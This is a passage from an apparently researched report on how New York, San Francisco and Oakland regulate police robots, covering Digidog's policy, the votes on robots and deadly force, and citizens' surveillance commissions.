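- 3D mapping: a laser scanner made by Leica builds a three-dimensional model of the surroundings.
- Gas sensing: a detector continuously samples the air for chemical hazards. Police had not yet used it in the field.
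- Thermal imaging: a camera that sees in every direction also measures heat, and comes with sensitive microphones.

The department bought only one scanner and one gas detector for its two robots. Few residents would mind a robot that can detect a gas leak. But a robot that can open a bedroom door and map the room behind it raises questions that a camera on a pole does not, and residents had no chance to ask them.

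The public cameras policy also left out a rule that might have reassured people. The police had a page-and-a-half internal guide to Digidog, which forbade officers to arm it or use it as a weapon. New Yorkers who had read about Dallas therefore could not know that their police had ruled out doing the same. The public policy was stricter than the guide about deployments, which only the chief of department, the highest-ranking uniformed officer, could authorise. Officers who relied on the guide would not have found that requirement in it.

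In the policy, the police wrote that the equipment had no known health and safety issues, a stock sentence they used in most of their 36 policies. Boston Dynamics warns in the robot's manual of broken bones, amputated fingers and death, and advises people to stay at least two metres away and not to use the robot in homes. The only time police used one of the new robots in 2023, they took it into a home. In a siege, that might well be safer than sending in an officer, but nothing in the policy indicated that anyone had weighed the risk.

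The audit made seven recommendations, starting with a separate policy for Digidog. That September, police accepted five, at least in principle, and rejected two, including one to track whether officers used each technology as its policy described. In *S.T.O.P. Welcomes OIG Report On NYPD Violations of Surveillance Transparency Law*, Albert Fox Cahn, the director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a civil liberties group, accused the police of breaking the law "year after year". The auditors wrote more mildly that grouping technologies undermined the law's goals. The law was vague about grouping, so a judge might have ruled for either side.

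### The amendments of 2025

The police had accepted a recommendation in principle without committing to a date, and by early 2025 Digidog still had no policy of its own. That February, the investigation commissioner, Jocelyn Strauber, presented the findings to the council (citymeetings.nyc, *Findings on DigiDog and other surveillance technologies from 2023 report*, 2025). On 10 April the council passed two amendments to the POST Act. Adams neither signed nor vetoed them, and they became law in May.

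The more important law, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 56 of 2025*, settles the argument over grouping technologies. Technologies are now distinct "where they differ in function", and each new and distinct technology needs its own policy, with its own notice and comment period. The law's examples include fixed cameras, remote-controlled aerial cameras and "cameras attached to autonomous robots". If the police cover one product under several policies, they must explain publicly why it doesn't need its own.

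The law also addresses many of the auditors' complaints. Police must normally name the maker and model of each device and the outside bodies that can see its data. They must search for known physical hazards, including any that manufacturers have warned about, and repeat the search every year. They must also consider whether the technology itself, not just the policy, might affect some groups more than others.

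The list's example of "autonomous robots" fits Digidog poorly, because Digidog is remotely operated, with some autonomous functions. Read narrowly, the phrase would cover the subway patrol robot but not Digidog, which had caused most of the trouble. But the list is open-ended, and a robot that climbs stairs and opens doors plainly differs in function from a fixed camera.

The law's treatment of software updates could also cause difficulty later. Police need no addendum for a routine update that does not "materially alter surveillance functions or capabilities", and they make the first judgment on whether it does. If an update let Digidog search a building by itself, the police could argue that its surveillance had not changed because it carried the same cameras and microphones. Residents would probably see a large difference between a robot that an officer steers and one that searches on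 its own.

The second amendment, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 54 of 2025* (2025), requires the police to promptly give the auditors, on request, an itemised list of all surveillance technologies and their functions. Every six months the police must also report which technologies they have acquired or stopped using. Neither amendment gives the council a vote on any technology.

### The robot policy of February 2026

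Local Law 56 gave the police 270 days to bring their existing policies into line. That period ended in the first week of February 2026, and the department published its revised policies on February 4. One of them, NYPD's *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), moved Digidog out of the cameras policy. It also covers the PackBot 525 and the Avatar, two small tracked robots that officers drive from a distance. In a note on the revision, the police say they created a separate policy because of the robots' "differing functionality", a point the auditors had been making since 2022.

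The policy prohibits police from using the robots for surveillance, routine patrol, traffic enforcement, crowd control, or immobilising a vehicle or a suspect. It also rules out facial recognition and any other biometric measurement. The promise about biometric measurement is doubtful because the robots have thermal cameras. In 2024 the auditors treated thermal imaging as a biometric measurement and called a similar statement about Digidog false.

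The 2026 restrictions use softer wording on weapons than the old internal guide, which stated that a four-legged robot "will not" be a weapon or carry one. They describe the robots as "not designed for or equipped with" weapons. This describes the present equipment, and Dallas's robot would have fit the description until the night the police armed it. The safety section, three pages later, is plainer and lists using a robot as a weapon or under water among the things police "should not" do. Together the two passages amount to a ban that is now public, though the department can revise it without anyone else's approval.

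Under the heading "Autonomous Operation", police state that trained officers operate the robots manually and that an operator stays at the scene in continuous control. This is probably what officers do, but the account leaves out Spot's autonomous functions, such as walking a learned route by itself. Boston Dynamics advertises that the arm can open doors semi-autonomously. According to the company's earlier advertising, the model that police bought in 2023 came with unlimited use of the route-walking feature. The policy neither mentions nor forbids these functions. To switch on route-walking, the department would presumably have to publish an addendum first, because it had not disclosed that use, but it would not need approval from anyone outside the department.

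Police also state that they do not record, store or retain any video, sound or sensor data from the robots, although the equipment may be able to. This is valuable protection for anyone whose home a robot enters, because there is no footage to leak, turn up in another investigation or reach the immigration authorities. But auditors have no footage either, so if a tenant complained that officers had used Digidog to look through her flat under cover of an emergency, the inspector general could not check her complaint against video. Police point out in the policy that a public records request would fail too.

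The remaining record is a log of each deployment, with the date, time, place, purpose, operator and authorising officer. The log should at least prevent another dispute over whether there were three uses or six, but it can't show whether the stated purpose was the real one. Keeping the video for a short time and letting only investigators see it would have been a compromise. The department had some experience with short retention, having kept the subway patrol robot's footage for 30 days.

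Digidog's use has become easier to authorise. Under the cameras policy of December 2023, only the chief of department could approve it. Now a supervisor in the emergency or technical unit can do so. This may be sensible, because waiting for the chief's approval could delay the response to an emergency such as a hostage-taking. But the police loosened the rule in a document that was meant to improve oversight, and did not mention the change in the revision note.

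The grouping problem is smaller now, but it remains. The inspector general's test allows one policy to cover several technologies if they are substantially similar and the police make clear which information applies to which device. The three robots probably meet the first condition, since all are remote-controlled and climb stairs. The second is harder to meet, because the policy describes each robot's size and movement separately but attributes thermal cameras, payloads and an arm to "Tactical Robots" in general, so a reader can't tell which robot has what. The policy now mentions gas detection, the arm and the thermal cameras, but the section on capabilities leaves out the 3D laser scanner, and lasers come up only in a safety warning. Unless the police have got rid of the scanner, one of the omissions from 2023 remains despite the new law. Some of the old text also remains, including a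 reference to the data of "situational awareness cameras" in a passage on outside access.

In its April 2026 report, the New York City Department of Investigation nevertheless marked the recommendation for a separate Digidog policy as implemented, along with four others from the 2024 audit. The police had at first rejected 14 of the 15 recommendations in the 2022 audit. The report listed six of the 15 as implemented, three as partly implemented, two as accepted in principle, one as under consideration and three as rejected. Some of this change came before the February revision, but eight recommendations moved directly from rejected to at least accepted in principle in the latest round, and the report attributes most of the change to the revised policies. The amendment, which set a deadline, achieved much more than three years of non-binding recommendations had.

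Two of the three proposals that the report still lists as rejected concern the data terms in the department's supplier contracts. This is odd, because Local Law 54 already requires the police to hand over those terms. The third would create a working group of council members and community organisations to help revise the policies.

The robot policy came out five weeks after Zohran Mamdani became mayor. A law passed under Adams had set the deadline, so the timing is little evidence of Mamdani's view of Digidog, and he does not appear to have announced any change to the programme. The police have told the inspector general in their six-monthly updates that they acquired no new surveillance technology. They also continue to reject the 2024 recommendation to monitor whether officers use each technology as its policy describes. An auditor who wants to test the ban on using Digidog for surveillance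 has to start from a log that the police wrote.

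## San Francisco's votes on robots and deadly force

A California law, AB 481, requires elected officials to approve police robots and drones, which lets them reject a robot. New York's council could only demand the contract for its city's robot dog. When San Francisco's police sought approval under the law, the city's legislators voted to let them use robots to kill, then voted to forbid it a week later.

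### What AB 481 requires

David Chiu, who then represented San Francisco in the state assembly and is now the city attorney, sponsored the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2021. The State of California's *Government Code Section 7070* and the five sections after it contain the text, which lists 15 categories of "military equipment", starting with remotely piloted ground and air vehicles. The list also includes armoured vehicles, assault rifles, explosive tools for breaking down doors, tear gas and rubber bullets. The term is misleading because, as the California Department of Justice's *Guidance for Preparing Assembly Bill 481 “Military Equipment” Use Policies* (2024) explains, the equipment need not come from the military or resemble anything soldiers use.

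The term "remotely piloted" describes nearly every robot that police now drive, but it describes a patrol robot that steers itself around a car park less accurately. An autonomous robot with a weapon would still need approval, because armed vehicles "of any kind" have their own category. An unarmed one might not be covered until the elected body used its power to add it to the list.

Police must write a use policy for the equipment, and the elected body must adopt it by ordinance at a public meeting where residents can speak. Police must post the draft on their website at least 30 days before the hearing. For each type of equipment, they must state how many they want, what it can do, how long it should last, what it costs and what training its operators need. They must also list the authorised uses, name whoever has independent oversight, and explain how residents can complain. The statute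 defines a type by the manufacturer's model number, which leaves less room for the argument New York's police had with their auditors over whether a walking robot was a kind of camera.

The elected body may approve the policy only if it finds that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe, that the policy will protect residents' rights, and that any purchase is reasonably cost-effective. It must also find that police followed the previous policy or corrected their lapses.

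Like the ACLU's model ordinance, AB 481 requires police to get approval however they acquire equipment, and again before they use equipment they already own for a new purpose or in a new manner. Dallas police put existing equipment to a new use when they armed a bomb-disposal robot with explosives, and AB 481 has no emergency exception that would have covered such a use.

The law gave departments until 1 May 2022 to begin seeking approval for equipment they already had. If the elected body has not approved a policy within 180 days of receiving it, police must stop using the equipment until it does.

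Once they have approval, police must publish a report every year on how they used each type of equipment, what it cost, any complaints or violations, and what they intend to buy next. Within 30 days of publication, they must hold a public meeting where residents can ask questions. The elected body then votes on whether to renew its approval. If a type of equipment no longer meets the standards, the body must withdraw approval or require changes to the policy.

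The law overrides city charters, and cities may add stricter rules. But it sets no penalty for violations and, unlike the ACLU's model bill, gives residents no express right to sue. State police agencies must publish a policy but don't need approval for it.

### The drafts of 2022

San Francisco is both a city and a county, and its 11-member Board of Supervisors serves as its council. The board's Rules Committee took up the police draft on 11 July 2022. The American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker organisation that campaigns against military equipment in police departments, reported in *San Francisco Police Break State Law, Illegally Acquire Surveillance Drones* that police had started the process some weeks after the state's deadline.

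The San Francisco Police Department owned 17 ground robots, 12 of them working. The most expensive model in its *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* is a Remotec F5A from 2012, which cost about $268,000, climbs stairs and can lift more than 85 pounds. Mission Local (2022), a San Francisco news site, reported that Dallas had used the same model to kill, but the report relied on an identification that the Dallas police corrected two days after making it. The San Francisco police told the site that they had never used a robot to attack anyone.

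Nobody in the city had set out to make a rule on robots and force. AB 481 requires police to state authorised uses, but it doesn't directly address force by robots. According to AFSC, the first police draft did not specify how robots were to be used, so it left open whether one could hurt anyone. Aaron Peskin, the supervisor who chaired the Rules Committee, noticed the gap.

If the board had approved a policy that did not mention deadly force, its effect would have been debatable. The statute requires approval for any new manner of use, so a resident could have argued that police still needed approval to use robots for deadly force. Police could have answered that the policy did not rule it out and that their ordinary rules on force already applied. Jennifer Tu, an AFSC fellow who followed the new policies around the state, told Mission Local that most departments seemed to have left robots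 out and that most policies probably left room for force.

Peskin inserted a sentence that barred police from using robots for force "against any person". The following week, police replaced it with one that made a robot "a deadly force option" when the risk of death to officers or the public was imminent and outweighed "any other force option". The wording is muddled, since a risk can't outweigh an option, but it clearly allowed police to kill with robots in those circumstances.

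He accepted it, telling Mission Local that police had persuaded him that "there could be scenarios where deployment of lethal force was the only option". On 14 November he and the committee's other members, Rafael Mandelman and Connie Chan, voted unanimously to send the policy to the full board.

The robots were one item in a long inventory, and supervisors also disputed other items. Police at first left out 608 semi-automatic assault rifles, 64 machine guns and 15 submachine guns, added them when Peskin objected, then removed 375 of the rifles because the chief considered them "standard-issue service weapons". The statute exempts such weapons but doesn't define them, so a police chief can shorten the list of equipment that needs approval by deciding what is standard. An ACLU lawyer told Mission Local that the exemption could not cover assault rifles.

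### Approval on 29 November

About a week before the board's vote, Mission Local published an article in which Tifanei Moyer, a civil rights lawyer, described a "dystopian future" where people debated whether police could use robots to execute citizens without trial. It also reported that police had no specific plan for how a robot would deliver deadly force. They wanted permission first and would work out the method if a case arose.

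The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2022) for 29 November show that opponents came close to changing the policy that day. Supervisor Hillary Ronen's amendment failed by five votes to six. The minutes describe it only as modifications to the equipment policy, but given who supported it, it was probably a ban or close to one. Peskin seconded the amendment, then withdrew and voted against it.

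He offered two amendments. The first, which passed 9 to 2, allowed officers to use a robot to kill only after trying other kinds of force or de-escalation, or after evaluating them and concluding that they would not work. The second, which passed unanimously, allowed only the chief, the assistant chief of operations or the deputy chief of special operations to authorise such use. The board then approved the whole policy 8 to 3, with Ronen, Dean Preston and the board's president, Shamann Walton, voting against it.

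The second amendment was stronger because it took the decision away from officers in the middle of a siege. Opponents still considered it a token check, since all three officials belonged to the police department. The first added less than it seemed to, because officers did not have to try alternatives they judged would fail. Dallas's chief had made that judgment in 2016, so the San Francisco rule would probably have allowed that killing too. EFF pointed out that the policy allowed robots to be used in all arrests and all searches with a warrant, and perhaps at some protests.

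Chan gave a different reason for her vote. She said state law required the board to approve the use of the equipment, according to Newser's (2022) summary of Associated Press reports. The law did require a decision, and without approval police would eventually have had to stop using the bomb robots. But the board could approve the robots for bomb work but not for killing, as it did the next week.

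San Francisco's police chief, William Scott, welcomed the vote in a department statement. He called the robots "a last resort option" and said mass violence was becoming more common, so police needed a way to save lives if it happened in the city. The department said it had no plans to put guns on robots. It had in mind using robots to carry explosive charges that could breach a building and "incapacitate or disorient" a violent or armed person inside, and it admitted that the charges could kill.

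Scott's argument is strongest for a siege like the one in Dallas. It is weaker for the massacre that police cited most prominently, the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas. The ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco’s Killer Robot Debate*, which tells the story from AFSC's side, reports that under questioning it became clear that a lethal robot would not have been safe or effective there. The gunman fired on a concert from a high hotel room for about ten minutes, less time than the Dallas police took just to come up with their plan and decide on it.

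AFSC's case against the robots relied heavily on racial disparities in police killings. Between 2013 and 2021, San Francisco police killed Black people at 9.7 times the rate of white people, and Latino people at 4.3 times the rate. AFSC expected robots to make this worse because they let officers kill impersonally. However, these figures come from killings by officers who were present, and it is unsettled whether distance makes police more willing to kill.

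### The reversal of 6 December

An ordinance in San Francisco needs two votes, normally a week apart, and the second is usually a formality. After the first vote, national and foreign news organisations covered the story, and civil rights groups and unions condemned the decision. On Monday 5 December, more than 100 people protested at City Hall, according to Preston's statement, *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course*. Several supervisors joined them.

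Preston's statement also mentions doubts about whether the first vote had met the state's transparency rules. He may have meant the rule that police must post a draft for 30 days before a hearing, since the board had rewritten the clause on deadly force on the day it voted. But if that rule applies to amendments, the reversal would have broken it too.

On 6 December, the board voted 8 to 3 to ban deadly robots and then approved the amended policy 11 to 0, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2022). It voted separately and unanimously to send a copy of the robot section back to committee. Other accounts of the ban vote differ. Newser reported that it was unanimous, while the ACLU of Northern California gives it as 8 to 3. Campaigners quoted in Aaron Swartz Day's *Transcription & Video/Audio of “No Killer Robots” Press Conference* (2022) also gave 8 to 3,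 but thought that vote included sending the policy back to committee.

| Date in 2022 | What the supervisors voted on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29 November | Ronen's amendment | Failed, 5–6 |
| 29 November | Police must try or rule out other options before using a robot to kill | Passed, 9–2 |
| 29 November | Only three senior officers may authorise it | Passed, 11–0 |
| 29 November | Policy with deadly use allowed, first reading | Passed, 8–3 |
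| 6 December | Delete the November amendments without adding a ban | Passed, 6–5, then rescinded, 11–0 |
| 6 December | Delete them and ban deadly use | Passed, 8–3 |
| 6 December | Policy with the ban, first reading again | Passed, 11–0 |
| 6 December | Send a copy of the robot section to committee | Passed, 11–0 |
| 13 December | Policy with the ban, final passage | Passed, 10–1 |

The 6 to 5 vote on Peskin's first motion that day looks like a mistake. The motion only deleted the amendments he had added in November. The underlying policy still contained the police's earlier sentence on deadly force, so the motion would apparently have left deadly force in place with fewer limits. Ronen and Walton, who both wanted a ban, voted no. Ronen then asked the board to undo the vote, and Peskin moved the same deletion again with a ban attached.

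Supervisors Chan, Peskin, Gordon Mar, Myrna Melgar and Ahsha Safaí approved the policy in November but supported the ban in December. Mar said he had become "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022). Matt Dorsey, Mandelman and Catherine Stefani voted against the ban. Symon (2022), in the California Globe, reported a complaint from opponents of the ban that the supervisors did not care whether officers' lives were at risk.

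No new information about the robots emerged during the week, but the attention was new. The police had the same machines and still had no plan to arm them. AFSC concludes that most elected officials avoid limiting the police unless residents press them to. That fits Peskin, who dropped his own ban when police objected and revived it after the protests. It fits Chan, Mar and Melgar less well, because they had already voted for Ronen's amendment in November. The protests probably gave those three a second chance to vote as they had wanted to, and won over the few colleagues they still needed.

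AB 481 brought the policy before the board, and without it the police might have kept their bomb robots for years with no rule on force. But the law did not make the supervisors closely examine what they were approving. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022) makes the state-required findings for the whole inventory, from rifles to robots, in one sentence. That sentence declares the equipment necessary because there is no reasonable alternative. The board was prepared to make this finding when the policy allowed police to kill with robots, and made it again a week later when the policy no longer did.

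### The ban since 2022

The board gave the ordinance final approval on 13 December, with only Dorsey voting against it, and the policy took effect in January 2023. The San Francisco Police Department (2023) posted a version that includes the new sentence "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." The department still posts it in 2026.

The copy of the robot section went to the Rules Committee so that supervisors could discuss deadly force at greater length, and perhaps allow it in limited cases. The referral appears not to have changed the policy. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Resolution No. 390-26* (2026), which renewed the board's approval on 30 June 2026, cited only the December 2022 ordinance as the approved policy, so the temporary answer was still in place.

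The ban covers only deadly force, whereas Peskin's original proposal would have forbidden police from using robots to apply any force against people. After the November vote, the department classed an explosive charge delivered by robot as an intermediate force option, which moves up a category only if it causes serious injury or death. Police could therefore argue that a charge meant to stun someone behind a wall is not "a deadly force option", even though they have acknowledged that it might kill. The more natural reading is that the ban covers any weapon known to be potentially lethal, and a department would be taking a large risk by relying on the narrower reading.

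Another section of the policy contains a similar ambiguity. It covers two devices called pan disrupters, which attach to a robot and use a shotgun shell to blast water into a suspected bomb. The policy groups them with explosive door-breaching tools and allows police to use anything in that group in encounters with barricaded suspects. The ban on deadly force by robot should still apply, but the section on disrupters doesn't repeat it.

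### What the annual reports show

In the first year under the ban, police used throwable robots 48 times to look for suspects during searches and critical incidents. They used a large Remotec robot twice, once on a suspected explosive and once to make a home safe to enter during a warrant search. These figures come from 48 Hills' *Cops used robots for search warrants, and now want a robot dog* (2024), which wrongly states that the 2022 vote gave police the right to use armed robots that kill. The board withdrew that permission before it took effect.

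The report with those figures was due in January 2024. Police posted it on 11 June, according to AFSC, after Preston sent a formal letter demanding it. The public meeting had to follow within 30 days. Police gave Preston 17 July as the date of a Police Commission hearing, 36 days after they posted the report. Nobody was penalized for either delay because the law doesn't provide for a penalty.

Preston's questions did produce information about Spot, the robot dog that police had said in the report they wanted to explore buying. In their reply, the San Francisco Police Department's *Inquiry regarding Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2023 Annual Report* (2024), police put the cost at $269,800, said they had seen a virtual demonstration but had not decided to buy, and promised not to use the robot for deadly force. New York's council had needed a subpoena to learn the cost of the police department's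 robot dog, which the department had already leased by then.

In 2025, police used the throwable robots seven times and the others only in training, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026). They reported no injuries, complaints or violations, and planned to buy new robots only to replace broken ones. The department doesn't explain why uses fell from 48 to seven, but drones are a likely cause. It had no drones in 2023 and 98 by the time of this report, including 27 of a small model that it uses mainly indoors, where officers would once have thrown in a robot.

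The report covers drone flights only from January to August, though the law requires the full calendar year, and its entry on submachine guns still refers to 2024. It lists the yearly cost of the 17 robots as $1,445, the same figure as in the original policy. The statute requires this cost to include staff time, but $85 per robot can hardly do so. In 2022 the police told AFSC that they could not track the hours officers spend on such equipment.

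Public interest has also faded. Police held seven community meetings on their equipment in early 2025, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Resolution No. 368-25* (2025). In February 2026 they held two, one online and one at a police station, and received no public feedback at either, according to slides that the San Francisco Police Department prepared for its commission. The supervisors renewed their approval 11 to 0 in both years. Dorsey and Mandelman, who had opposed the ban, were among them, but the votes also covered other equipment, including armoured trucks and tear gas, and the two may not have considered the robots.

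### Proposition E

Fifteen months after the supervisors banned deadly robots, San Francisco's voters gave the police more freedom to use technology. Mayor London Breed put Proposition E on the ballot for 5 March 2024, and it passed by 120,529 votes to 102,288 (54% to 46%), according to Ballotpedia's *San Francisco, California, Proposition E*.

Before the vote on Proposition E, San Francisco had one of the stricter surveillance ordinances in the country. Police needed the supervisors' approval before they acquired or used surveillance technology. Under Proposition E, they can start using it at once and have a year to submit a policy. In *Implementation of Proposition E* (Cabrera, 2024), the deputy city attorney explained to officials that police can then keep using the technology unless the supervisors pass an ordinance disapproving the policy. As a result, inaction by the supervisors no longer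 prevents police from using a technology.

The rules for drones are looser. *Proposition E* (San Francisco Department of Elections, 2024) lets police use them alongside or instead of car chases and to assist active criminal investigations. It fully exempts these flights from the surveillance ordinance, including its ban on facial recognition. It also lets the police chief approve new public cameras after a neighbourhood meeting, a decision the Police Commission used to make.

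Police must still limit their use of technology to legitimate law enforcement and may not use it to interfere with free speech. They must also delete footage of public places within 30 days, unless a captain or higher-ranking officer decides that an open investigation needs it for longer.

The measure made these changes hard to undo. Until 1 January 2027, the supervisors need eight of 11 votes to amend its main chapter, which includes the rules on drones. After that, a simple majority will be enough. But they may not amend the one-year rule for other surveillance technology, according to Cabrera, so in practice only another ballot measure could restore the old approval rule.

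Supporters argued that oversight was delaying useful tools. A member of Breed's staff told the supervisors that police would have a year "to experiment" and see how new technology worked, as quoted in Reason's *Proposition E Would Make It Easier for Police To Surveil San Francisco*. Supervisors can judge a device better from a year of results than from a sales brochure, but by then the police have paid for it, trained officers on it and perhaps solved cases with it, which makes it much harder for supervisors to refuse it. The ACLU of Northern California called the measure "dangerous and misleading" and warned that it would weaken oversight and accountability.

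The result is poor evidence of what voters thought about surveillance. Proposition E also loosened the rules on car chases, cut officers' paperwork and restricted the Police Commission, and voters had to accept or reject all of it together. Most of the attention went to the chases and the commission, according to Mission Local (2024). The campaign for it had raised more than $1.4 million by February, with the technology investor Chris Larsen among the major donors. Still, more than 220,000 people voted on a published text. If democratic control means that residents or their representatives decide what police may use, San Francisco exercised it as much in 2024 as in 2022, and the 2024 vote gave the police more discretion.

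However, city voters could not repeal a state law, and AB 481 still required the supervisors to approve drones. A week before the election, the police department's policy manager, Asja Steeves, wrote in an internal email quoted by DroneXL (2024) that "Prop. E does not supersede state law." She suggested starting the approval process after the vote if the department wanted to "stay out of the political fray".

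Police acquired six drones on 1 May 2024 without the supervisors' approval. They disclosed the purchase, worth about $39,000 with accessories, in their July reply to Preston. They wrote in the same letter that, after January 2022, they needed the supervisors' approval before acquiring any category of equipment missing from the original policy. That policy covered ground robots but not drones, so by the department's own account of the law, it bought the drones too early.

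Scott said that police had complied fully. Mission Local (2024) reported that at a press conference in August he pointed to a drone ordinance pending before the supervisors. But the statute requires approval before a purchase, and police had already flown a drone over the 4 July fireworks in the Mission district. The supervisors approved a drone policy later that year and the department kept its drones, so it got the same result as if it had followed the law, but sooner.

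Proposition E did not lift the ban on deadly robots. The measure overrides conflicting city ordinances, but not provisions that state law requires. Under AB 481, police still need a vote before they use a robot in a way the supervisors have not approved. If San Francisco bought Spot, the supervisors would have to approve the robot and its permitted uses in advance, but the surveillance ordinance would give police a year to submit a policy on its cameras.

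The new default already applies to other equipment. In 2026, as police were finishing a trial of electronic location trackers begun under Proposition E, they asked the San Francisco Board of Supervisors to adopt a policy for the trackers. The board noted in the resulting ordinance that police could continue using them unless it voted to disapprove.

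## Oakland and San Diego: approval rules with a citizens' commission

Oakland has the kind of approval rule that Proposition E weakened in San Francisco. Police must first take each surveillance technology to the Privacy Advisory Commission, nine volunteers who study the proposal in public and advise the city council before it votes. San Diego adopted a similar system in 2022. The council makes the decision in both cities, so the volunteers can influence it only if the police give them accurate information and the council listens.

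The Oakland commission grew out of a dispute over the Domain Awareness Center, a federally funded surveillance network that the city planned in 2013 to extend from its port and airport to the streets. The network would have combined licence plate readers, gunshot detectors, facial recognition software and more than 700 cameras, including some in schools and public housing, according to The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021). Residents and the ACLU of Northern California objected, and the council confined the project to the port and airport. In January 2016 the council set up the permanent commission, with a seat for each of the seven council districts, one for the citywide council member and one for the mayor. The surveillance ordinance followed in May 2018.

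The commission had some early successes. At its second meeting, a deputy police chief explained publicly for the first time how the department used cell-site simulators, which imitate phone towers to locate a phone. Police had used them since 2006. The commission drafted a policy that required a warrant and yearly reports, and the council adopted it. The commission also looked into police help with a 2017 immigration raid and uncovered a little-known agreement with ICE, the federal immigration agency. The council later ended that agreement.

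### The procedure, step by step

Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) sets out the following steps for new technology.

1. Notice: before city staff apply for a grant or invite proposals from suppliers, they must tell the commission's chair, who puts the plan on the next agenda.
2. Impact report and draft policy: the report describes how the technology works, where the department will use it, what it costs and how it might harm civil liberties. It must also explain why each alternative is inadequate and describe any bad experiences elsewhere. The draft policy lists permitted uses, who may see the data, how long the department keeps it and what happens to staff who break the rules.
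3. Commission review: the volunteers recommend that the council adopt, change or reject the policy. If they make no recommendation within 90 days, the department can go to the council without one.
4. Council vote: at a public hearing, the council must consider the commission's advice. It may approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs, that the proposal will safeguard civil liberties, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well.
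5. Annual report: the department reports on uses, data sharing, complaints, violations, costs and whether the technology has worked. The commission reviews the report, and the council reconsiders its finding. If the council reverses it, the city must stop using the technology.

The rules cover police robots because of their cameras. The annual report must normally identify the race of each person a technology is used on, though the commission can waive this if gathering the information would be too intrusive or too much work.

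Pandey and Saxena (2026) point out in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* that the wording binds the council, which cannot lawfully approve a technology until it has considered the commission's recommendation. But that duty is easy to meet, and the ordinance doesn't define how to weigh a faster arrest against a loss of privacy, so a majority that wants a technology can usually find that its benefits outweigh its costs.

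The rules for equipment the city already had are weaker. Staff had to list it, the commission ranked the items by their threat to civil liberties, and departments then had to submit at least one policy a month, starting with the highest-ranked items. They could keep using everything on the list in the meantime. A department must stop using an item if the commission misses its 90-day deadline and the council then fails to approve the item within four meetings. The 90 days start only after the department submits a policy, so a department that submits nothing can keep using its equipment unless a lawsuit stops it.

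Police may use unapproved technology when they believe in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. They may also use it at events that draw at least 10,000 people and might attract national media, if there is reason to expect an emergency. They must stop when the emergency or event ends, discard data they don't need for an investigation, and report to the commission at its next meeting. They must normally return borrowed equipment within seven days. The ACLU's model ordinance makes an exception only for declared emergencies.

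Anyone may ask a judge to enforce the ordinance or a policy adopted under it. Anyone the city surveils in violation of the rules can recover at least $1,000 or $100 per day of the violation, whichever is greater, and the city pays the legal fees of plaintiffs who win. AB 481 contains no such right to sue.

### The shotgun on the robot

Oakland's debate over armed robots took place before a subcommittee of the Police Commission, the volunteer civilian body that oversees the police department. The subcommittee had received a draft policy for the department's military equipment, which state law AB 481 required the city council to approve. Oakland also has its own ordinance on military equipment, and the Oakland Police Department's *Departmental General Order K-7* cites both laws.

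At a Zoom meeting on 21 September 2022, Lieutenant Omar Daza-Quiroz described the pan disrupter, the robot attachment that San Francisco police also keep for suspected bombs. He said officers took special care to check that its shotgun shell was blank. Jennifer Tu, the AFSC fellow and a member of the subcommittee, asked whether a live round would fit and what would happen if someone loaded one. "And you'd be getting a shotgun round," he answered, according to The Intercept's *Oakland Cops Hope to Arm Robots With Lethal Shotguns* (2022).

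Commissioner Jesse Hsieh asked whether the department planned to do that. Daza-Quiroz said no, but then raised the possibility that officers might be unable to reach a gunman barricaded in a house. Tu asked whether the policy could forbid live rounds in the robot, according to *Calif. PD Looks at Using Robots Armed with Shotgun Rounds*. Daza-Quiroz did not want a prohibition because police might need the option later.

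The police came to the meeting without a plan for an armed robot. They had never tried a live round in the disrupter because they feared breaking a $3,000 attachment. But once Tu asked, they wanted to keep the option open. Daza-Quiroz told The Intercept that the department had in mind its $280,000 Andros Mark V-A1, the model Dallas police used to kill Micah Johnson.

The police argued that nobody can foresee every emergency. Another lieutenant, Joseph Turner, said the officers in Dallas surely had not expected to deliver a bomb by robot, and Daza-Quiroz said the department's ordinary rules on force would still apply. The police favoured wording that would allow lethal use in "certain catastrophic, high-risk, high-threat, mass casualty events". Tu objected that "high-risk" and "high-threat" were undefined. When The Intercept asked for a definition, Daza-Quiroz replied that such incidents vary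 in scope and nature.

Turner's example is a fair reason to discuss whether police should be allowed to use lethal robots, but it does not justify leaving that decision to the officers at the scene. Unlike the police in Dallas that night, Oakland had time to decide, and a department that later wanted lethal robots could go back to the council and request them under specific conditions.

After weeks of negotiation, the police and the commission agreed to ban all offensive use of robots against people, except for pepper spray. The agreement was due before the council on 18 October, six weeks before San Francisco's supervisors voted to allow deadly robots. Tu suspected that the police conceded because further argument might have made them miss the deadline for submitting the policy and lose the legal right to operate their robots at all. The police did not confirm this, but it is plausible because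 AB 481 penalizes delay, whereas Oakland's surveillance ordinance lets police keep using old equipment while they wait.

The ban is in DGO I 26, the Oakland Police Department's order on robots. The order forbids live ammunition in the disrupter and bars officers from using the disrupter, the robot's arm or its window-breaking tool as force on a person. A footnote lets officers use the arm to poke someone to get their attention or to pull someone out of danger. Oakland's ban is stricter than San Francisco's, which covers only deadly force.

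The exception for pepper spray is less clear. The order requires officers to get a supervisor's approval before using such chemicals for crowd control, but its list of situations in which they may deploy a robot does not include ordinary protests. Police could read the passage as permission to use a robot to spray a crowd at an event that is on the list, such as a sideshow (an illegal street gathering where drivers perform stunts).

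Daza-Quiroz said the department would not arm robots with lethal rounds "anytime soon" but was still researching the option. The agreement kept the department from arming a robot for the time being, but he still thought there were "many more scenarios" besides a sniper in which police might want to.

Under the order, the Privacy Advisory Commission also receives annual reports on the robots. The commission's ordinance directs it to study data and civil liberties, so it might not have asked what fits into the barrel. Tu's subcommittee was reviewing weapons, and she found the problem by asking a follow-up question about a safety check.

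### Missing audits and the first lawsuit

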